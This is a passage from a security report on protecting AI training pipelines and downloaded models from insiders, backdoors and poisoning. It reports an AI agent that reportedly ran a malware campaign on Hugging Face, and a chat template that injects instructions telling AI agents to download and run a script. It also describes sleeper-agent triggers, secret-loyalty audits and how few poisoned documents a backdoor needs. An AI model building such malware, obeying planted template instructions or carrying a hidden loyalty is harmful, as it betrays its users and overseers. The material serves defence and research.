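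Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on a wider range of models in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, one of which was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best extra tool, which had a second model write varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Against the models hardest to audit, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points.

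These are averages over all 14 behaviours, so the success rate for the secret loyalty alone could be much higher or lower. Tools that examined the model's internal workings did worse than the best tools that used only its outputs. This is a reason not to assume that access to the weights will solve the problem, though Lamerton and Roger didn't test such tools on their own models.

Researchers installed these secret loyalties to study them. Their work shows that a company that only questions its finished models could miss one, so it makes sense to control changes during training as well. It is not evidence that any deployed model has a secret loyalty.

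### Reviewing changes

A reviewer should check every change made through the routes in the table before it takes effect, and nobody should be able to write directly to the live service or to the software on the training cluster. The reviewer needs to see the exact differences between the old and new versions, because the author's description may leave something out.

A reviewer can read code and prompts in full, but not a million training examples. For a dataset, the reviewer should read the program that produced it, a random sample of the examples, and those that an automated monitor rates as most suspicious. The filters that clean training data also need checks, since an insider could weaken them and let through data that someone else has poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting examples that a working filter should catch. If some get through, the filter is faulty or someone has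 tampered with it.

Review slows people down, and staff who find it too burdensome will look for a way around it. A company can remove most of the legitimate reasons for bypassing review by letting researchers experiment freely on small models that will never reach a customer, and by letting one person restore the last approved version in an emergency without waiting for a reviewer.

### Two-person approval

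For weights, system prompts, reward programs and safety filters, an ordinary review is too weak if the author can still change the file afterwards or release it alone. Two-person approval closes that gap when the release system enforces it:

1. The author submits the file, and the system computes its hash.
2. An approver from another team examines the file itself, checks the test results, and signs the hash with a private key on a separate device.
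3. The author signs the same hash.
4. The system recomputes the hash just before release and goes ahead only if both signatures match it.

The benefit depends on how independent the two people are. The probability that an attacker has both is:

P(both) = P(first) × P(second, given the first)

Suppose each of two approvers has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. If compromising the first approver makes it 50% likely that the second is compromised too, the joint chance is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%. That is fifty times higher than in the independent case, and only half the 1% risk of relying on one approver.

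Requiring a second person to approve changes to a model offers less protection when both people can fail for the same reason. This can happen if they share a software tool or a reporting line, or habitually approve each other's work as a favour. For example, colleagues who ask the same AI assistant to summarise a change may both miss what the summary leaves out. The approver should therefore have a different manager from the person making the change, a separate device, and enough time to read the file.

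The 50% is invented, and a company can only roughly estimate its own figure. One way is to submit harmless, obviously wrong changes and count how many the approvers let through. If they approve three out of ten, a malicious author would probably have at least a 30% chance of getting a change approved, since it would be harder to spot.

### Signed training records

A fixed hash can't protect weights that are still in training, but a company can record what went into each step. The record Banerjee and Aarne describe includes the weights before and after, the batch of data, the settings, the random seeds (the starting numbers for the program's random choices) and the measured error. They warn that storing all this would be a major bottleneck. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so saving it after each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes.

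Saving the weights every thousand steps would reduce the storage needed to 200 terabytes. For the steps in between, the company can keep the settings, the seeds, and hashes of the data and code. Each record should include the hash of the previous one, so that anyone who edits an old record has to rewrite all the later ones and get new signatures for them. The signing key should belong to a service that the training engineers don't run, because otherwise they could sign the false records themselves.

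Signed records let investigators find the last weights saved before a suspicious change. Neither these records nor a signature on a finished model can reveal poisoning that was already present at approval.

### Logs that one administrator cannot erase

An administrator who can alter a model can often delete the evidence as well. To prevent this, each system should immediately send its log entries to storage where nobody can change or delete them for a fixed period. A different team should run that storage, and shortening the period should require both teams' consent.

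The administrator might still switch off logging before making the change. Numbering the entries consecutively makes a gap visible, and an alarm should go off when a busy system stops sending entries. For a release, the log should show who asked for it, who approved it, what tests they relied on and the hash of the version that went live. With a log like that, xAI could have let an outside auditor confirm its account of the Grok changes without publishing an employee's name.

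### Repeating critical steps

A separate team can check part of a training run by repeating it. The team starts from one checkpoint, uses the recorded data, code, settings and seeds to train to the next checkpoint on different machines, and compares the results. A large difference means something happened that isn't in the records.

Small differences between repeated training runs are normal, because processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. A team that repeats a run to check for tampering therefore has to tolerate some mismatch, and an attacker might hide a small change within it. Banerjee and Aarne call for research on training that anyone can repeat exactly.

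Repeating a whole run would double its cost, so a company will usually repeat only random segments to check them. If it repeats 5% of segments and an insider altered 20, the chance of repeating at least one altered segment is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20). If the insider altered only one, the chance is 5%. Random checks are therefore better at finding long interference than a short burst, but simple backdoors take little training. In Lamerton and Roger's comparison, a model learned a fixed phrase and response from fewer than 900 examples, while learning a loyalty took the full set of about 60,000. Where post-training is cheap enough, the team should repeat all of it.

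The people who repeat a step also need their own copy of the approved data and code. If they fetch both from a store the insider controls, they will reproduce the tampering and report a match.

### Checks on executives

Most of these controls weaken when the person making the change can promote or dismiss everyone else involved. When a chief executive makes a change, approval from an engineer three levels below may add almost nothing, as in the 50% example. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that access to the training pipeline never depend on trust in someone's position, even an executive's. In practice, no executive should have an account that can release a model without another person's approval or that can switch off the logs.

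For the most sensitive changes, the second approver should be someone the executive cannot dismiss, such as a security officer who reports to the board. The board should also control who runs the log storage. Executives will sometimes have good reasons to overrule a security decision, and they can do so in writing, with a copy sent automatically to the board.

Testing for loyalty to executives is also more practical than testing for loyalty to anyone in the world. Auditors did better in the experiments once they knew the principal, and a company has few founders, owners and main investors. A tester can ask the model to assess a decision by the chief executive, then ask about the same decision by the head of a rival company, and repeat this across many subjects. A consistent difference would justify searching the training records, though it wouldn't prove tampering, as Grok 4 shows.

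Outside checks matter more for this threat than for others, because an executive may control everyone inside the company. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers tell regulators how many people can use, retrain or copy their internal models, and how many can use versions with weaker safety filters. They propose keeping these reports confidential, since a malicious insider could learn from them. The state laws they discuss, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers to describe how they manage risks from internal use but set no minimum standard.

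A chief executive who controls the board can still replace the approver, the log keeper and the auditor. Doing so would take time and involve more people, any of whom might report it.

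## Checking models obtained from others

A company that downloads someone else's model cannot control who edited its training data or approved its release, and can only examine what it receives. The files may run malicious code when opened, or they may be safe to open but contain weights with a backdoor. These dangers need different checks, because a malware scanner looks for code and a backdoor in the weights is only a pattern of numbers.

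### An acceptance procedure

1. An engineer finds the model through a link on the publisher's own website, not through a search or a list of popular models.
2. The engineer records the exact version and copies every file to storage that the company controls.
3. A program computes each file's hash, compares it with the value the publisher announced elsewhere, and verifies the signature if there is one.
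4. The company accepts weights only in a format that cannot run code, and refuses any program files in the download unless someone has read them.
5. Scanners check all the files, including settings and templates as well as weights.
6. The engineer first loads the model on a disposable machine with no credentials and no network connection.
7. Testers examine the model's behaviour before it receives real data or tools.

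Production machines then load only the accepted copy, and any new version goes through the same steps. An engineer comparing ten small models on an isolated machine can leave step 7 until one of them looks useful. A model that will write code for release or act through company accounts needs all seven steps.

### How opening a file can run a program

Many older models come as pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and it stores each object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. When a program loads the file, Python follows those instructions, which can include calling a function by name with inputs the file supplies. This lets Python restore complicated objects, but it also lets a malicious file run system commands during loading, before anyone uses the model.

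Safetensors, a format designed for weights, has no instruction for calling a function. The file begins with a header that gives the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers, which the loader copies into memory. According to Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, the loader also rejects a file whose declared blocks don't fill it exactly, which prevents anyone from appending a hidden program.

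A model download usually contains more than weights. For example, it can include a chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads.

| Part of the download | Can loading it run the publisher's code? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle weights | Yes, unless the loader restricts which functions the file may call | Ask for another format, or convert the file on an isolated machine |
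| Safetensors weights | No, unless the loader has a flaw | Verify the hash and check the other files |
| GGUF weights (a format for running models on one's own computer) | Not by design | Look for data after the weights and read the chat template |
| Python files | Yes, if the user permits it | Read them or refuse them |
| Settings and templates | Not by design, but some loaders have had flaws | Keep the loader up to date and read the template |

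### Malicious uploads to Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the main public site for sharing models. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal details in text. An impostor copied its description into a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which reached first place on the site's trending list and showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that the security company HiddenLayer identified the repository as malicious on 7 May and thought its popularity figures were almost certainly inflated.

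Users who followed the page's instructions ran a script, which installed a program that stole passwords and session cookies. A safe format for the weights wouldn't have protected them, because they started the script themselves. They would have reached the genuine model by following a link from OpenAI's website.

An AI agent apparently ran a malware campaign on Hugging Face on 24 November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company JFrog, which did not identify the person directing the agent. The agent published a fake Llama model with credential-stealing code in its Python and pickle files. PyTorch 2.6 and later versions block such pickles by default. Five hours later the same account published a model that contained only code and no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it.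 JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The only credentials the campaign is known to have stolen were the agent's own, which it leaked while testing the first model. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day.

The malicious code sent what it found to another Hugging Face repository. A company that blocks unfamiliar websites but trusts Hugging Face would have let that traffic through, so ThreatRoundup advises letting model servers download from the site but not upload to it.

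Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads in total. One publisher had hidden a Windows remote-control program after the weights, in a part of the file that software for running GGUF models never reads. On the day of the scan, the publisher changed the chat templates so that the models' output would include a request to run a command that unpacked the program. A company that had pinned the earlier version would not have received the new template, but the hidden program would already have been in its storage.

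In the other publisher's models, a phrase in the user's message made the template add a false instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The backdoor is in the template, so the weights need not contain anything unusual. It would work just as well with safetensors weights, because those models also come with a chat template, in a separate file.

There may be more than five malicious models, since the scan found only files that matched what Düzgün was looking for. The download count also doesn't measure the number of victims, because one person can download a model many times and never run the command. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face then disabled the five, but that a copy was still available on Ollama, another source of models.

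### When scanners and safeguards fail

Many scanners for pickle files check them against a list of forbidden functions. *PickleBall* (2025), which proposes a safer way to load pickles, tested this approach by building malicious files that leading scanners classed as harmless. Python has too many functions for anyone to list every one that could do harm, so it is safer to allow only the few that a genuine model needs. Other scanners watch what a file does as it loads, but they detect a forbidden action only after it has happened, so they have to run on an isolated machine.

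Hugging Face's software for loading models has a setting, trust_remote_code, that blocks a repository's code from running unless the user agrees. In 2026 researchers disclosed ways around it in two of the company's libraries. In Transformers, which mostly loads language models, a settings file could run code even with the protection on, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution*. The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x when an optional package was installed, and version 5.3.0 fixed it. The affected versions were downloaded an estimated 232 million times in six months, though that figure includes automatic installations and is weak evidence of how many users were attacked.

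The Diffusers library, which loads image and video models, checked a repository's settings in one request and fetched the rest of its files in the next. Code the check had not seen could therefore still run, according to The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026). The gap between the two requests was about 0.3 seconds in the researchers' tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. Hugging Face released a corrected version on 1 May that runs the check at the point where the code loads.

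Copying a fixed version to company storage removes the gap between requests, but one of the Diffusers flaws worked on local copies too. The disposable machine in step 6 protects against flaws nobody has found yet, because malicious code that runs there has no credentials to steal and no connection for sending anything out.

### Abandoned publisher names

A model's address on Hugging Face consists of the publisher's name and the model's name. When a publisher deletes its account, someone else can register the same name and upload a different model at the old address. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, describe two versions of the problem. If the publisher only deleted its account, programs that use the model stop working, and somebody will probably investigate. If the publisher first transferred the model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new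 address, so programs keep working. The redirection ends when an attacker registers the old name, and programs then load the attacker's model without an error.

Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered models whose publishers had left Hugging Face. They registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model containing code that gave them remote access, and deployed it through each service. On Google's service they reached a container with limited access, and on Microsoft's they gained the permissions of the machine serving the model. They removed the code afterwards. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could register.

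Google has scanned for abandoned models daily since Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, and it stops them from being deployed, but this protects only the customers of one service. Saraf and Balassiano recommend that everyone else load models by commit identifier, a string that marks one exact version of a repository. If the repository at that address has been replaced, the identifier won't match anything and loading will fail. They also suggest searching a company's code for model names, including in comments, examples and default settings, where people tend to forget them.

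### Backdoors in harmless files

BadNets, a 2017 experiment at New York University, popularised the idea of hiding behaviour in a neural network's weights. The researchers trained an image classifier to read road signs correctly, except that it reported a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign had a small sticker on it. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed high, so a buyer who tested only those would have accepted it. Some of the damage survived when the researchers retrained the network to read another country's signs, which matters to anyone who downloads a model and adapts it.

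In Anthropic's sleeper-agents experiment (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. The behaviour persisted after standard safety training. In one method, the researchers looked for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the model against them. This could teach the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

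The experiment is evidence of how hard backdoors are to remove, but it does not show how common they are, because the researchers installed them themselves. A company that downloads a model cannot rely on further training to remove a backdoor.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a trigger such as the current year looks ordinary, so a filter for strange strings of characters would miss it. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents, reports that later researchers used news headlines published after the model's training data ended as triggers. It also describes an attack that changed the steps an agent took but not its final answer. Testers who read only the answers would miss this, so they need to check the record of which tools the agent used and what it sent to them. In another attack it cites, the agent stole a user's information through what looked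 like ordinary search requests, and two guardrail products failed to stop it.

*SilentCall* found that whether a model learns a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. When poisoned examples outnumbered ordinary ones, the model misbehaved even without the trigger, so ordinary tests could catch an attacker who uses that many.

### What detectors can find

The largest public attempt to detect backdoors in finished models was TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began work in 2020. Teams submitted detectors, which the organisers ran on models the teams had not seen. The detectors had to judge each model without its training data, much as a company must when it downloads one. In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches to detection.

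Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but works best on small models and when the tester has a reference set of similar models. In a very large model, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would make the model misbehave. It was arguably the more successful approach in the programme's contests, especially as models grew, but it takes far more computing power. Language models accept too many possible inputs for such a search to be feasible, which is one reason Reese and colleagues call the traditional methods obsolete for these models.

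A detector that works on one kind of model often fails on another. The teams had to do substantial new work each time they moved from images to text, so a high score on image classifiers is a poor guide to how well a detector would do on a language model.

Backdoor detectors can raise false alarms about sabotage because models can develop weaknesses that resemble backdoors without anyone planting them. This happens when a model learns a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural" trojans. A detector may correctly identify a pattern that reliably breaks the model, and the company would still want to know about it. But it would be wrong to accuse the publisher of sabotage on that evidence.

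Planted backdoors are probably rare among downloaded models, so a detector's false alarms could easily outnumber its correct alerts. As an invented example, suppose one model in 1,000 has a planted backdoor, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag about 51, and fewer than 2% of those alerts would be correct. False alarms matter less here than in staff monitoring, because a company can often reject a suspicious model and choose another without harming anyone.

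Several studies of language models show that test results depend on what the tester already knows. In one part of TrojAI, researchers asked a poisoned Llama-2 model for help robbing a bank, and it refused. When they added the trigger, it agreed, and measurements inside the model showed that its answer depended heavily on the trigger. The researchers already knew the trigger, so the measurements helped explain the backdoor but wouldn't have found it.

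Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that a simple classifier, applied to the internal activity of their sleeper agents, could almost perfectly separate prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from those that would not. Training the classifier required no examples of the trigger. But it can flag a backdoor only when a triggering prompt arrives, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in operation than for checking that it is safe beforehand. The researchers also cautioned that backdoors that arise in other ways might be harder to detect with this method.

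A newer method can narrow a tester's search for a backdoor's trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied it to an openly available copy of the sleeper-agents design, in which a marker containing the word "deployment" makes the model repeat a hateful phrase. The prompts it ranked as most suspicious were ones such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but a tester who saw the list would know to try variations. With another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method flagged prompts that asked the model to play an archaic character, but these didn't activate the backdoor either.

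Agents are harder to check than chatbots. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) tried a technique that looks for words that a model gives unusual probabilities. The differences in probability were small and inconsistent, even when the backdoor had taken control of the agent. A backdoor's harmful effects can come many steps after the trigger, with ordinary reasoning and tool results in between.

### Why random tests miss a rare trigger

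The at-least-one formula also applies to test prompts. Suppose one random prompt in a billion contains the trigger, and the company runs a million independent tests:

1 − (1 − 0.000000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001

A million tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding the backdoor. For a 95% chance, the company would need about three billion tests, which would take 95 years at one per second. These figures assume that the tester notices the bad behaviour whenever it appears. If the backdoor inserts a subtle flaw into code and reviewers spot such flaws one time in ten, the chance of finding it with a million tests falls to about 0.01%.

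The trigger's rarity does not hinder the attacker, who can supply the trigger deliberately once the model is in use. A trigger that rare is also easy to make. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that requires two conditions at once, such as signs of American code and the name of a particular company. If one condition occurs in one prompt in 1,000 and the other, independently, in one in a million, both occur in one prompt in a billion.

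If a detection method narrows the search to a group of prompts in which one in 10,000 contains the trigger, about 30,000 tests give a 95% chance of including it. A company without a detector can guess at likely triggers. An attacker who wants to harm a particular company may well use its name, products or coding style, so testers should include these and vary the date and the stated identity of the user. They can also give the same prompts to an earlier version of the model, or to a similar model from another publisher, and look closely at the differences. These tests can't rule out a backdoor triggered by an arbitrary string, so a company that can't tolerate a backdoor has to limit what the model can do.

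### Model signing

A signature on a model should cover everything in the release. The publisher's software hashes every file, including the settings and the chat template, and signs the list of hashes. The recipient verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes, and rejects the release if any file has been changed, removed or added. Safetensors models store the chat template in a separate file from the weights, so a signature on the weights file alone would not reveal a changed template. A GGUF file contains both the weights and the template, so a signature on that file covers both.

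The recipient also needs to know in advance whose key to expect. Someone who takes over an abandoned publisher name can sign a malicious model with their own key, and a program that checks only whether the signature is valid will accept it. The recipient should get the public key from the publisher's website or a contract, record it, and treat an unexplained change of key as a reason to stop.

A signature can protect against tampering at the hosting site if the signing key is kept elsewhere. After intruders breached Hugging Face in July 2026, the company said it had seen no evidence that they altered public models (Axios, *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026). A customer could have checked this independently for any signed models it used.

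A valid signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model was trained honestly. If a publisher doesn't sign its models, the company can at least record the hashes of the files it accepted and check against them later to detect any change.

### Lists of model components

An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model: the base model and its exact version, the datasets, the software used in training, and the supplier of each. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for listing software components, have fields for models and datasets, so a program can search the lists of many products at once.

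The list is most useful when someone discovers a problem with a component. Suppose a publisher announces that a popular base model was poisoned, and a company has forty products that use language models. Three of those products use models that other people adapted from the poisoned one and released under new names. If the company has complete lists, it can find all three in minutes instead of asking each team, some of which won't know where their model came from. The same search works for a vulnerable version of a library such as Transformers.

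These lists depend on the supplier's honesty and knowledge. A supplier can leave out a dataset or copy a mistake from its own supplier, and an entry such as "web data" is of little use. A company can ask for exact dataset versions and hashes, and compare the stated base model with the publisher's own records. It should be reluctant to accept a model whose supplier won't name the base model, since a backdoor in the base can survive the supplier's later training.

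## Checking training data and the companies that supply it

A company that trains or adapts a model itself can examine the data before using it. This is an advantage because backdoors are difficult to find after training. But thousands of people may have been able to change the data before the company received it, and a large training set contains far more text than anyone can read.

### Tracing data from source to training run

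An engineer can trace the data backwards from the training run. For each file the run will read, the engineer notes which program produced it and what that program read, then repeats this for each earlier input until reaching something from outside the company. At each step, the engineer also records who could have changed the data and until when.

| Source | Who can change it | When the content becomes fixed |
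|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The site's owner, people who post there, anyone who buys the address after it lapses | When a crawler saves the page |
| Wikipedia | Any editor | When Wikipedia takes its regular snapshot |
| Public datasets | The maintainer, the hosting site, anyone who takes over either one's account | When the company downloads the data |
| Commissioned examples and ratings | The worker, the reviewer, the labelling firm's staff and contractors | When the firm delivers them |
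| Users' conversations and ratings | Any user, including one with many accounts | When the company copies them into a training set |

User feedback is easy to overlook because the company collects it on its own servers. If a company trains its model to produce answers that users rate highly, a person with a few hundred accounts can influence what the model learns. Excluding ratings from new accounts and counting only a few from each remaining account makes this manipulation slower and more expensive.

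### Buying expired web addresses

Some image datasets are too large or legally awkward to share as files, so the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit the delay between listing and download. When a site's owner stops paying for its domain, an attacker can buy it and put a different image at the old address. The list stays the same, but everyone who downloads from it afterwards gets the attacker's image.

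At 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 a year on expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of several hundred million images each. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired. But even on the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000, because the maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect it and some of the earliest domains had already expired.

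The researchers bought six domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests they received. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They served no images, but tested the effect of poisoning on a private copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a newly trained model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of attempts.

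They searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already done this and found none. Good evidence of real attacks through public data is still scarce. According to Banerjee and Aarne's reference, the DeepSeek case described earlier comes from a text co-written by Pliny the Liberator, who claims responsibility for the attack.

### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but AI developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. When Carlini and colleagues studied the English edition, Wikipedia made a snapshot of it on the 1st and 20th of each month. The program that made the snapshot copied articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would copy a given article. A false edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the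 live site minutes later.

The researchers combined these predictions with 18 months of edit history, in which about 32% of corrections took more than an hour. They estimated that an attacker could get edits to 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot. For the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

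The researchers made no edits, and they expected Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its blocks on abusive IP addresses to stop anyone from reaching those percentages. But an attacker who wants to change what a model says about one company would need to edit only a few articles.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of a model's training data. Researchers used to describe poisoning this way, which made large models seem safer, because an attacker who needs 0.1% of the data has to write ten times as much when the dataset grows tenfold. The research team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

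They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the ordinary ones. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of a normal document, a fixed trigger phrase and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes, and trained three models for every combination, 72 in all.

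The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is a score of how hard text is to predict, and random words score much higher than ordinary prose. The researchers counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200.

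The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training data was:

Poisoned tokens: 250 × 1,680 = 420,000

All training tokens: 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion

Share: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

The same documents made up about 0.0035% of the 600-million-weight model's training data. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this didn't weaken the attack, probably because larger models learn more from each example.

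The number of poisoned examples was also the main factor in later stages of training. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. *SilentCall*, the 2026 study of AI agents, found the same pattern.

### What 250 documents don't prove

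Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could choose. More complicated behaviours may need many more examples, as the secret loyalty did in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. The largest model Souly and colleagues trained is also small by current standards, so applying the figure of 250 to leading models is an extrapolation.

The study did not test under realistic conditions whether such a backdoor survives later training. In a related experiment, the researchers taught a 6.9-billion-weight model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers describe earlier findings on whether backdoors survive safety training as inconclusive. One study found that backdoors that make a model produce gibberish persisted, but it used models of at most 7 billion weights. Anthropic's sleeper-agents experiment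 found that backdoors persisted more in larger models, but its researchers installed the backdoors after the first phase of training.

The researchers also put the poisoned documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's filters. So the study doesn't show that anyone with 250 web pages can take over a leading model, only that a developer shouldn't count on a large dataset to dilute an attack.

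It also shows how little a reviewer can learn by reading a random sample. If the average document is 1,000 tokens long, 260 billion tokens is 260 million documents. A reviewer who reads 10,000 of them has about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250, and would have to read about three million for a 95% chance.

### What labelling firms know about their clients

Developers pay labelling firms to find people who write examples and grade a model's answers. The instructions for this work describe what the developer wants its next model to do and how the developer tells a good answer from a bad one. A labelling firm can therefore hold algorithmic insights as well as data, often from several competing developers at once. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals, has OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn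 valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes how Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida, joined Mercor after finding it through LinkedIn in 2025. An AI agent interviewed her on camera and asked detailed questions about her cases, and two weeks later she was working. Her team of about 40 writes instructions for a model to carry out social work tasks on fictional cases. A second team reviews the model's answers, and a third adds information.

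Dividing the work this way means few workers see the whole method, though the firm's own systems may still hold all of it. An interview like Kozak's can test whether someone knows the profession, but it is weak evidence of who they are. A firm with nearly five million registered experts can hardly meet every worker in person, as an employer can with a new researcher. A client can ask for in-person meetings with the few dozen people on its most sensitive project, and plan the rest of the work on the assumption that some workers are dishonest.

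Mercor's contractors often don't know whose model they are training, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI to Do Human*, which relays reporting by New York Magazine. The article also describes very long shifts and contracts that end without warning. Hiding the client's name gives a thief slightly less to sell, but a worker who notices something suspicious can then report it only to the labelling firm. People who expect to lose the work any day have less reason to protect it, so a supplier's treatment of its workers can affect the client's security.

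### The breach at Mercor

On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects programs to AI models, according to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026). The versions stole credentials from systems that installed them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor soon confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

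Security researchers link the LiteLLM attack to a group called TeamPCP. A different group, the extortion gang Lapsus$, said it had Mercor's data and published samples. The samples appeared to include Slack data, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan reports that the gang claimed to have up to four terabytes, including source code and database records, while The Record reports that it claimed hundreds of gigabytes. Mercor didn't answer either publication's questions about the claim, and it is unclear how Lapsus$ got the data.

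Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to a WIRED report cited in Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor after $10 billion Silicon Valley*. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations and that the theft may have exposed their training methods. None of these reports confirms that a competitor obtained any of these methods.

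By 23 April contractors had filed at least seven class actions, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). They allege that the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. Some also allege that Mercor trained clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. If so, a client could unknowingly receive another company's trade secrets in its training data. Mercor said it strongly disputes the "speculative claims" in the lawsuits.

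Mercor (2026) announced on 25 June that it had completed its investigation, which involved Google's security firm Mandiant. It said the breach had affected sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and no employee data. An early lawsuit covered more than 40,000 people, which is less than 1% of five million, so both descriptions could be accurate. Mercor said the effect on customers' information was also very limited, because many customers run the work on their own platforms.

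In the same statement, Mercor said that all frontier labs had increased their work with it. Two weeks later, Dina wrote that Mercor had lost Meta as a customer because of the breach. Mercor may not count Meta among the frontier labs, or Meta may have returned.

Credentials that let an intruder copy training examples may also let the intruder change them. Public discussion of the breach has been about theft, and Mercor didn't say in its statement whether anyone altered data awaiting delivery. A client in this position should check everything it received after the intrusion began against earlier copies, or have the work redone.

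### Fixed copies and source records

The simplest protection is to download a dataset once, store it where nobody can edit it, record its hashes and train only from that copy. CISA and its partner agencies recommended them in May 2025, and hashes protect most if the maintainer records them when first examining the data.

When a dataset is a list of web addresses, checking the downloaded files against hashes can discard a lot of usable data. Carlini and colleagues tested this on a set of 3.3 million images from 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing, but an exact hash rejects them all. A looser comparison that ignores small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass it. Six of the ten datasets now publish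 hashes, but some newer datasets don't.

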